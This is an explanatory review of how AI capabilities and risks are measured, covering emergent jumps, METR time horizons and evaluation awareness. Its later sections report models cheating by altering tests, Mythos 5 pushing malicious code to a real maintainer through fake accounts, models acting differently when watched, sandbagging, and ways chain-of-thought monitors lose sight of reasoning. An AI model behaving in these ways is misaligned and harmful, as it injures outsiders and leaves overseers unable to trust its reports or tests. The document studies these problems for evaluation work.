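Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test scores with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. They trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, models of every size scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For two of those four, the exam collections MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, the threshold remained when they instead measured the probability that a model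 gave to the right answer.

Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in Brier score before the threshold was not real progress. Suppose a model always gives option A a probability of 100% on a set of four-option questions. If the right answers are spread evenly, its Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% is no better at identifying the right answer but scores 0.75. An improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore mean only that a model has become less overconfident. Du and colleagues think that on four of the tasks in Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA analysis, only the largest model did better than it would have by giving every option equal probability, although they had to assume how the scores were scaled.

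A smooth metric can also cause the same error across tests. If larger models are generally less overconfident, their Brier scores will improve on many tests before they answer more questions correctly.

The common threshold of 2.2 is also weaker evidence than it would be if the four benchmarks were independent, because the other two were a set of maths word problems and its Chinese translation, and all four sets of scores came from the same training runs. The threshold also depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens, so it does not apply to other developers' models, whose losses outsiders usually cannot measure. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in toy models. Larger models learned to recall earlier sequences after fewer examples, but models of different sizes mostly learned this at about the same loss.

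Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but this team trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which affects the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models able to add longer numbers than they had trained on and others mostly failing. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who had trained one model of each size could easily have seen a jump.

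The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They also found clusters in a real language model after they reset part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained it on text that included some MMLU questions. When MMLU material made up 10% of the text, some versions scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and others scored 25% or more. Every multiple-choice test requires that format, so a model that learns this one skill could make real improvements on dozens of tests at once.

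Other small models also change abruptly during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to for a task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganisation of the model. The jumps reported by Wei and colleagues also coincided, but many of them depended on a pass mark, which these measures do not have.

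### Predicting the next jump

Wei considers the jumps notable in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* partly because they are hard to extrapolate from smaller models. A smooth metric might solve this problem. If accuracy per step has risen from 0.8 to 0.9 and the next model should reach 0.95, the formula predicts that success on ten-step tasks will rise from 35% to 60%. But forecasts for long tasks are sensitive to small errors in per-step accuracy. For 100 steps, an accuracy of 0.98 per step gives a 13% success rate, while 0.99 gives 37%. Forecasters also have to choose the metric in advance, because almost anyone can find a transformation that makes the curve smooth after seeing the results.

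Performance on many tasks does not follow a smooth trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. Performance on the others got worse, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose abruptly. The test setup also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in another, which gave models fewer answer choices and differed in other details. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise notes that performance on specific tasks remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully constructed metrics.

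Looking inside a model during training has worked better in at least one case. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts of when induction heads would appear. These small components help a model continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. The time when an earlier internal pattern formed correlated at 0.977 with the time when the heads emerged, and it gave a median warning of 975 training steps. The best rule based on loss was equally well correlated but gave only 50 steps' warning. The researchers measured false alarms by including training runs in which they had prevented the ability from developing. However, they knew which mechanism to look for, and forecasting a dangerous ability such as hacking would first require identifying its precursor.

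*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. As of November 2026, it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### When only the finished task matters

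An all-or-nothing score is right for some dangers. If stealing a file takes ten steps, an intruder who completes nine has not stolen it. The true level T is the chance of completing the whole attack, and a partial-credit score of 90% overstates it.

A score from single attempts may still understate the danger, because attackers can often try again. A model that succeeds in 11% of attempts has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes can also do better than pᴸ predicts.

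Evaluators can calculate both partial credit and full success from the same saved attempts. If several all-or-nothing scores jump together while partial credit rises smoothly, the jumps falsely signal a sudden change in the model. But the model can finish more tasks than before, so any safeguards tied to that level of ability should still apply.

Partial credit can also reveal progress while all-or-nothing scores are still low. In the five-test example, it would have shown that the earlier model got 90% of steps right, although no alarm had gone off. This would not prove that the alarms were close, because a model that does nine steps perfectly and can never do the tenth also averages 90%. Evaluators need to check which steps fail. Scattered errors suggest that the model may soon finish whole tasks, while repeated failure at one step means that it must first learn to do that step.

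## Automatically graded tasks compared with real work

A program grades the answers in most AI benchmarks, but much professional work has no such grader. A colleague decides whether a report is useful, and it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. If developers train models mainly on tasks that a program can check, scores on most benchmarks could rise together while the models' ability at other work rises more slowly.

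Results METR published in November 2026 fit this pattern. The best public models had even odds of completing checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### One format for most benchmarks

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) explains that reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can complete in several hours. Benchmarks in science, maths and coding all share these features, largely because the alternatives take more time and money. Removing even one of these features can change the result. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40% on this task,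 which people can probably do in well under half an hour.

Developers, like evaluators, favour tasks that can be graded automatically. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, so a huge number of attempts must be graded quickly. A program can do this for a maths answer or a piece of code, but not for a choice of research topic. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths. It warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

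The resulting error does not require a fault in any benchmark. Let w be the share of relevant work that a program can check, and let T_c and T_m be a model's ability at checkable and messier work. Overall ability is T = wT_c + (1 − w)T_m. A benchmark that measures T_c perfectly still misstates T by

B = T_c − T = (1 − w)(T_c − T_m)

Suppose half the work can be graded automatically, and in one year AI ability rises by 30 points on that half and by 10 on the other. Overall ability has risen by 20 points, but every automatically graded benchmark shows a rise of 30.

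The size of this error depends on the type of danger. An intruder can see at once whether an attack has worked, so w is close to 1 for hacking, and checkable tests are a fair guide. For running a research programme, w is much lower.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put AI ability into everyday units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

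P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

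A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

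METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely described, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. The people METR times have little background on each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew the project.

### Longer tasks and judgement tasks

By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which was still few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low.

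The November update added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's original forecast, although the tasks had changed. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

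The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, where a model cannot run its answer to see whether it works. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

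Models are nevertheless improving at evaluation design. A year earlier, METR had rated their designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". The standard is whether a design is "useful to METR", and a pass-or-fail standard like this can hide gradual progress. There are also too few of these tasks to support a trend line, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

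METR (2026) drew a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely.

### A robust trend with uncertain levels

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, tested how much these results depend on the human times by allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people who failed a task raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate how hard a task is when some experts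 fail it.

The doubling time is robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the trend's slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly four months of progress at the current rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and bias the slope.

Horizon levels are least certain for the newest models. In a March analysis of its statistical choices, METR (2026) concluded that the choice of tasks mattered most and could often change a horizon by a factor of two either way. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that change came from a few machine-learning tasks in which the model has to get the best possible value of a measurable result. Anthropic told METR that it had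 not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at this type of work.

The shape of the fitted curve can give a model a lower horizon for a better record. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. METR also suspects that it overestimates the length of its longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

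Multiplying human completion time by the same factor can also increase difficulty by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady improvement would have made horizons grow rapidly as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

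Defining the time horizon differently can change its growth rate by far more than 10%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. Horizons doubled every 1.9 months by that measure, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable statistical models that fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

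All of these reanalyses use METR's tasks. They make it unlikely that a statistical mistake produced the trend, but they cannot show whether the trend extends to work that a program cannot grade.

### Work that people judge

In 2025, METR compared automatic grading with human review by giving 18 real tasks from open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but when people judged the whole piece of work, they found none of it ready to use as it stood. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

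A later METR study used SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose tests reject some good fixes and accept some bad ones. METR asked maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written code that had passed those tests. They would have rejected about half of it. Part of that gap might close if the AI could revise its code in response to the maintainers' comments, as human contributors usually can. But the tests and the maintainers' reviews clearly measure different things, and leaderboards show only the test results.

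Productivity trials measure usefulness without grading the code. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so their own reports would also have been a misleading indicator.

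In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, but it considered the results unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial would have underestimated the speed-up. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current models.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided this problem by giving every participant AI, either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model is more useful to people, but the trial still used a checkable task, since a script's running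 time is easy to measure.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Developers can also count how often agents complete the work that employees give them, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

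In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that the usual forecasts are far too high. He calculates that at 80% success, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models as of September 1, the ratios he calculates are 133 and 177.

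| Source of the figure | Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| METR, best public models | 50% | up to 27 hours |
| Naam's projection for September 1 | 80% | 26.7 hours |
| OpenAI, internal tasks | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI, internal tasks | 80% | about 12 minutes, or 16 after an adjustment |
| Google, internal tasks | 80% | about 9 minutes |

The 12-minute figure is the one implied by Naam's ratio of 133, and Faisal gives the adjusted figure of 16.

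The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is a projection. Naam converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR horizon and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1. In November, METR found a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the projection looks too high, at least for public models.

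If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours instead has an 80% horizon one tenth as long, roughly the proportion for Opus 4.6, the latter would be 2.7 hours, or 10 to 18 times the internal figures. This estimate is also uncertain. METR cautions that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from the same simple curve, and other reasonable curves could double the 80% figure for recent models.

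The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. Test designers try to remove these, but an employee may ask for something impossible or leave out essential information. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, this would lower the 80% horizon to about 7 minutes by METR's formula, with no change in ability. If more than 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections, along with doubts about the index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

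METR may also measure human time differently from OpenAI and Google. Its figures are for people who are new to a task. If the companies count the time an employee familiar with the project would need, the same task looks shorter in their data.

The gap is smaller at around 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so METR's 27 hours is about 7 to 14 times as long, although the two figures may not describe the same models. OpenAI's earlier post in the series, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with an 80% horizon of a few minutes, because a system can complete some very long tasks while often failing at short, badly described ones.

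OpenAI itself reports a gap between benchmarks and internal work, but 33 and 41 are not reliable measures of its size. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, internal work would take about 18 months to reach today's benchmark level at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. But at METR's rate the benchmark horizon grows only 2.2-fold between June and October, so that trend could not have tripled the gap even if internal ability had stood still. Some of the widening must come from the projections or from a change in the internal tasks. OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down the measured horizon as ability rose.

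### Passing by breaking the rules

Another weakness of automatic grading is that a model may produce the required result without doing the task, for example by finding the answer file or altering the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can encourage it, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts. A model that learns to do this can do it on any test with a similar grader, so its scores in coding, machine learning and cybersecurity may all be too high.

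METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating by GPT-5, which METR detected with the help of an AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning. METR now uses both programs and manual review to check attempts for cheating before it publishes a time horizon, and it has changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. The behaviour can also affect systems outside the test, as when a model attacked a real software project in pursuit of its goal during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026.

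Detecting cheating makes the score more accurate but can make it understate the model's ability. Suppose a model could honestly solve 50 of 100 tasks. It cheats on 5 of those and on 10 others that it could not otherwise solve. If nobody notices, it scores 60. If evaluators mark all cheating as failure, it scores 45. Neither score matches its true ability, and two organisations using these different rules would differ by 15 points on the same attempts.

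### Where benchmark progress carries over

Mathematics provides the best evidence that rising scores reflect useful ability, because years of rising scores on maths benchmarks were followed by solutions to open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The models could not have memorized these proofs, because nobody had found them before, and could not have produced them by learning to match a narrow answer key.

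But a proof is highly checkable, and both problems were already precisely stated. These results show that ability carries over from tests to real problems of the same kind, but they are weaker evidence of ability to choose which problem to work on. METR found some evidence of wider progress, with similar exponential trends in other domains, although the horizons differed. METR also studied the pace of research inside Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence METR found most informative.

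AI research combines work that a program can check with messier work that needs judgement, so its pace depends on both. Suppose checkable work takes up 70% of a project's time, and AI makes that part ten times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of its original time, so it runs 2.7 times as fast. Even if the checkable part took no time, the project would run only 3.3 times as fast. A forecaster who looked only at checkable benchmarks would see the tenfold gain and miss this limit. Once the checkable part is fast, small improvements in judgement matter more than further large gains in coding, so the few tests of judgement become the more informative indicators.

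## Tests that models recognize and reasoning that stops being informative

Nearly every behavioural test of AI relies on the model acting during the test as it would in ordinary use. If a model can tell tests from real work and is more careful during tests, then tests for hacking, sabotage and dishonesty will all understate the risk. Evaluators check for this mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes while it works. In late 2026, both AISI and OpenAI reported that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

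### How recognition shifts many tests at once

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort mostly tests of what a model tends to do. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores lower than it could, can distort tests of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart list sandbagging among the reasons evaluators may fail to find a model's true limit. A larger token budget or a better scaffold would not correct it.

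Suppose that a model takes some harmful action in a fraction p of real tasks. It recognizes a fraction a of test runs, and in those runs it acts harmfully at only c times its usual rate. The test then shows

observed rate = p[1 − a(1 − c)]

so the shared error is B = −a(1 − c)p. The subject of the test does not appear in the formula.

Suppose two successive models both act harmfully in 10% of real tasks but never in a test they recognize (c = 0). The older model recognizes 10% of tests, so its observed rate is 9%. The newer one recognizes 95%, so its observed rate is 0.5%. The newer model looks 18 times as safe, although both are equally harmful in real use, and a developer who ran ten such tests would see a large improvement in all ten. If c is 1, recognition doesn't affect the observed rate. Evaluators therefore need to know both how often a model recognizes tests and how much its behaviour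 changes when it does.

Developers have begun to address the problem in their safety documents. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The assessments of hacking and manipulation have no section with that heading, although a model that recognizes it is being tested could distort those results in the same way.

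### The replay of the July 2026 incident

The most detailed evidence comes from AISI's investigation of its own accident. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the real internet. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), that model attempted 43 runs and was responsible for nine of the 10. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

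In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges, running each one two to five times per model. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main stated reason for stopping |
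|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models made far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. The fall in attacks could therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute it to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake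 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

According to the formula, recognition could explain the whole fall only if Mythos 5.1 recognized about 99.5% of runs as tests. This assumes that it is as willing to attack as Mythos 5 and holds back only when it recognizes a test. That rate is high but possible, since a single automated process produced all 100 scenarios and they may share telltale features.

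Nobody can measure recognition precisely enough to settle the question. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, though it had raised the idea unprompted in 2%. The 2% figure excludes any recognition that the model did not write down, and the 45% figure may be inflated because the question revealed that there had been an evaluation.

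The zero for GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence of good behaviour, because that model mostly stopped when it met practical obstacles. A more capable successor might overcome them, and attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. All eight results also depend on Opus 5, which simulated the environment for every model, including itself, and classified the results, so a blind spot in that model could affect them all.

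### The same models in a closer replay

A second experiment gave quite different results. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the original run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and let models continue from there in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

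Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. Two of the six, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, had almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios. The two experiments are not equivalent, because the second resumed an attack already under way and counted preparation as well as delivery. Even so, a near-zero rate in one test did not carry over to a closely related test by the same team. Only Opus 5.5 refrained in both, and its reasoning showed more suspicion that it was in an alignment test.

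The gap between answers and actions also affects tests that ask a model which action is right. All seven models would have done well on such a test. A safety assessment made up of questionnaires could therefore give consistent results across many topics and still miss how the models act during long tasks.

### When a model thinks its surroundings are simulated

A model may also decide that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. If it then attacks because it believes the victim is simulated, the test may show more misbehaviour than would occur in use. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol said this in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

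Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to discard bad behaviour just because the model says it is in a simulation, since models also say this when nothing is simulated. They cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, a safety document published with the model, which reports simulation awareness in 0.76% of traffic from real use inside OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems, which they broke into.

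A model's statement about whether a situation is real also doesn't reliably explain its behaviour. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, reports that Mythos 5 wrote "GitHub is genuinely real" during the July incident. It still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In the replay, evidence that the maintainer was real changed what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer much more than it changed what Mythos 5 did.

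### Written reasoning as a shared instrument

Most of these findings depend on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. AISI used it to count how often models recognized tests and to learn why they stopped attacking. METR used it to look for cheating and underperformance. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one AI system also commonly monitors another during ordinary use by reading its actions and reasoning. These checks cover different dangers, but the chain of thought is a coupling factor between them, so they all get worse if it becomes less informative.

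The dependence is a particular problem for measuring test recognition. Suppose one model mentions being tested in 40% of runs and its successor in 5%. The successor may recognize fewer tests, or it may recognize just as many and write about them less. If it recognizes just as many, an evaluator who uses the 5% rate to correct its safety scores would correct them too little.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned of this weakness in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They described the method as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how training decisions would affect it.

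One such decision is whether to penalise what a model writes. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and mention fewer of them.

A model can appear to take fewer shortcuts when it only mentions fewer of them. Suppose it takes 50 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks both before and after the penalty, but the share it leaves unmentioned rises from 10% to 40%. A monitor that catches every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would find 45 before the penalty and 30 after it, and would report a fall of one third. Five separate monitors would all report this fall if each relied on the reasoning.

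The chain of thought can also lose information without any such penalty, as models come to need it less. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

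These measurements concern what models can do, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's wider testing, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying how models are made. Models that were better at predicting text could also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls the ability to work without written reasoning and the ability to control it imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects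 monitoring written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. If so, the shared error will grow with models' true ability, and the checks will be least reliable for the models that most need checking.

Models can also write out plenty of reasoning that still misleads. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, models treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers found no clearly bad arguments that the maintainer was real, and they suspect that training had favoured whatever reasoning let a model finish its task. A monitor that searches for harmful intentions may find only a sincere-looking explanation that nobody will be hurt. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have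 missed one of its earlier incidents for this reason.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and sometimes it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra said its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs and attacked in 32%, so it must have done both in at least 21%. Well over half of its attacks came in runs where it had called the results fake, so a model can misbehave in a test even when it thinks its surroundings are artificial. But a model may see less reason for restraint if it thinks no real person is involved, so this result doesn't show that suspecting an alignment test has no effect on behavior. In the replay of the incident, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

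For deliberate underperformance, the evidence up to the end of 2025 was more reassuring. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) says that AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models could underperform when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. A month earlier, AISI had tested three Claude models and found no sabotage of research, though it cautioned that its method might miss sophisticated models that act only when confident of success. AISI's December 2026 report is less reassuring because, according to 凤凰网, models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

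### What fine-tuning can draw out

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, is a stronger check on underperformance because it does not rely on what the model says. If a model is holding back, training that rewards success should make it stop. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examines this argument in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. The paper's case for optimism is that "do not underperform" is a simple lesson that a model might learn from a few examples, much as a little training can remove a habit of refusing requests.

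The resulting score can serve as an upper limit on ability only if the training tasks include the kinds of task on which the model would underperform. Dangerous tasks are scarce, so a small training set may not represent the rest. The training also has to penalise underperformance. Human graders can do this only if they can tell a model's best work from something worse, and human examples can do it only if they are at least as good as what the model could produce. Both conditions become harder to meet as models overtake people. Even good examples may be too few to change the behaviour, and this sort of training may not bring out all of a model's abilities.

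Researchers can test the method by building a model to underperform and checking whether fine-tuning restores the ability they know it has. Redwood Research considers success with several kinds of underperformance fairly strong evidence that the method works. But artificial underperformance may differ from the kind that arises by itself. The test also can only confirm recovery up to a known level of ability, and nobody knows that level for a new model.

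Comparing a model's scores across benchmarks provides another check. Because benchmarks overlap so much, an unusually low score on one dangerous task should stand out. If the model instead underperformed on many tasks, developers would probably train this out while trying to improve its performance. Redwood Research acknowledges that the comparison works poorly for unfamiliar abilities, where nobody knows what score to expect.

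Fine-tuning also measures only how well a model is able to hack. It can't show whether the model would attack a stranger without permission, because training it to attack would change the inclination that the evaluator wants to measure. So even perfect fine-tuning would not explain the fall from 60% to 0.3% in AISI's scenarios.

### METR's judgement on GPT-5

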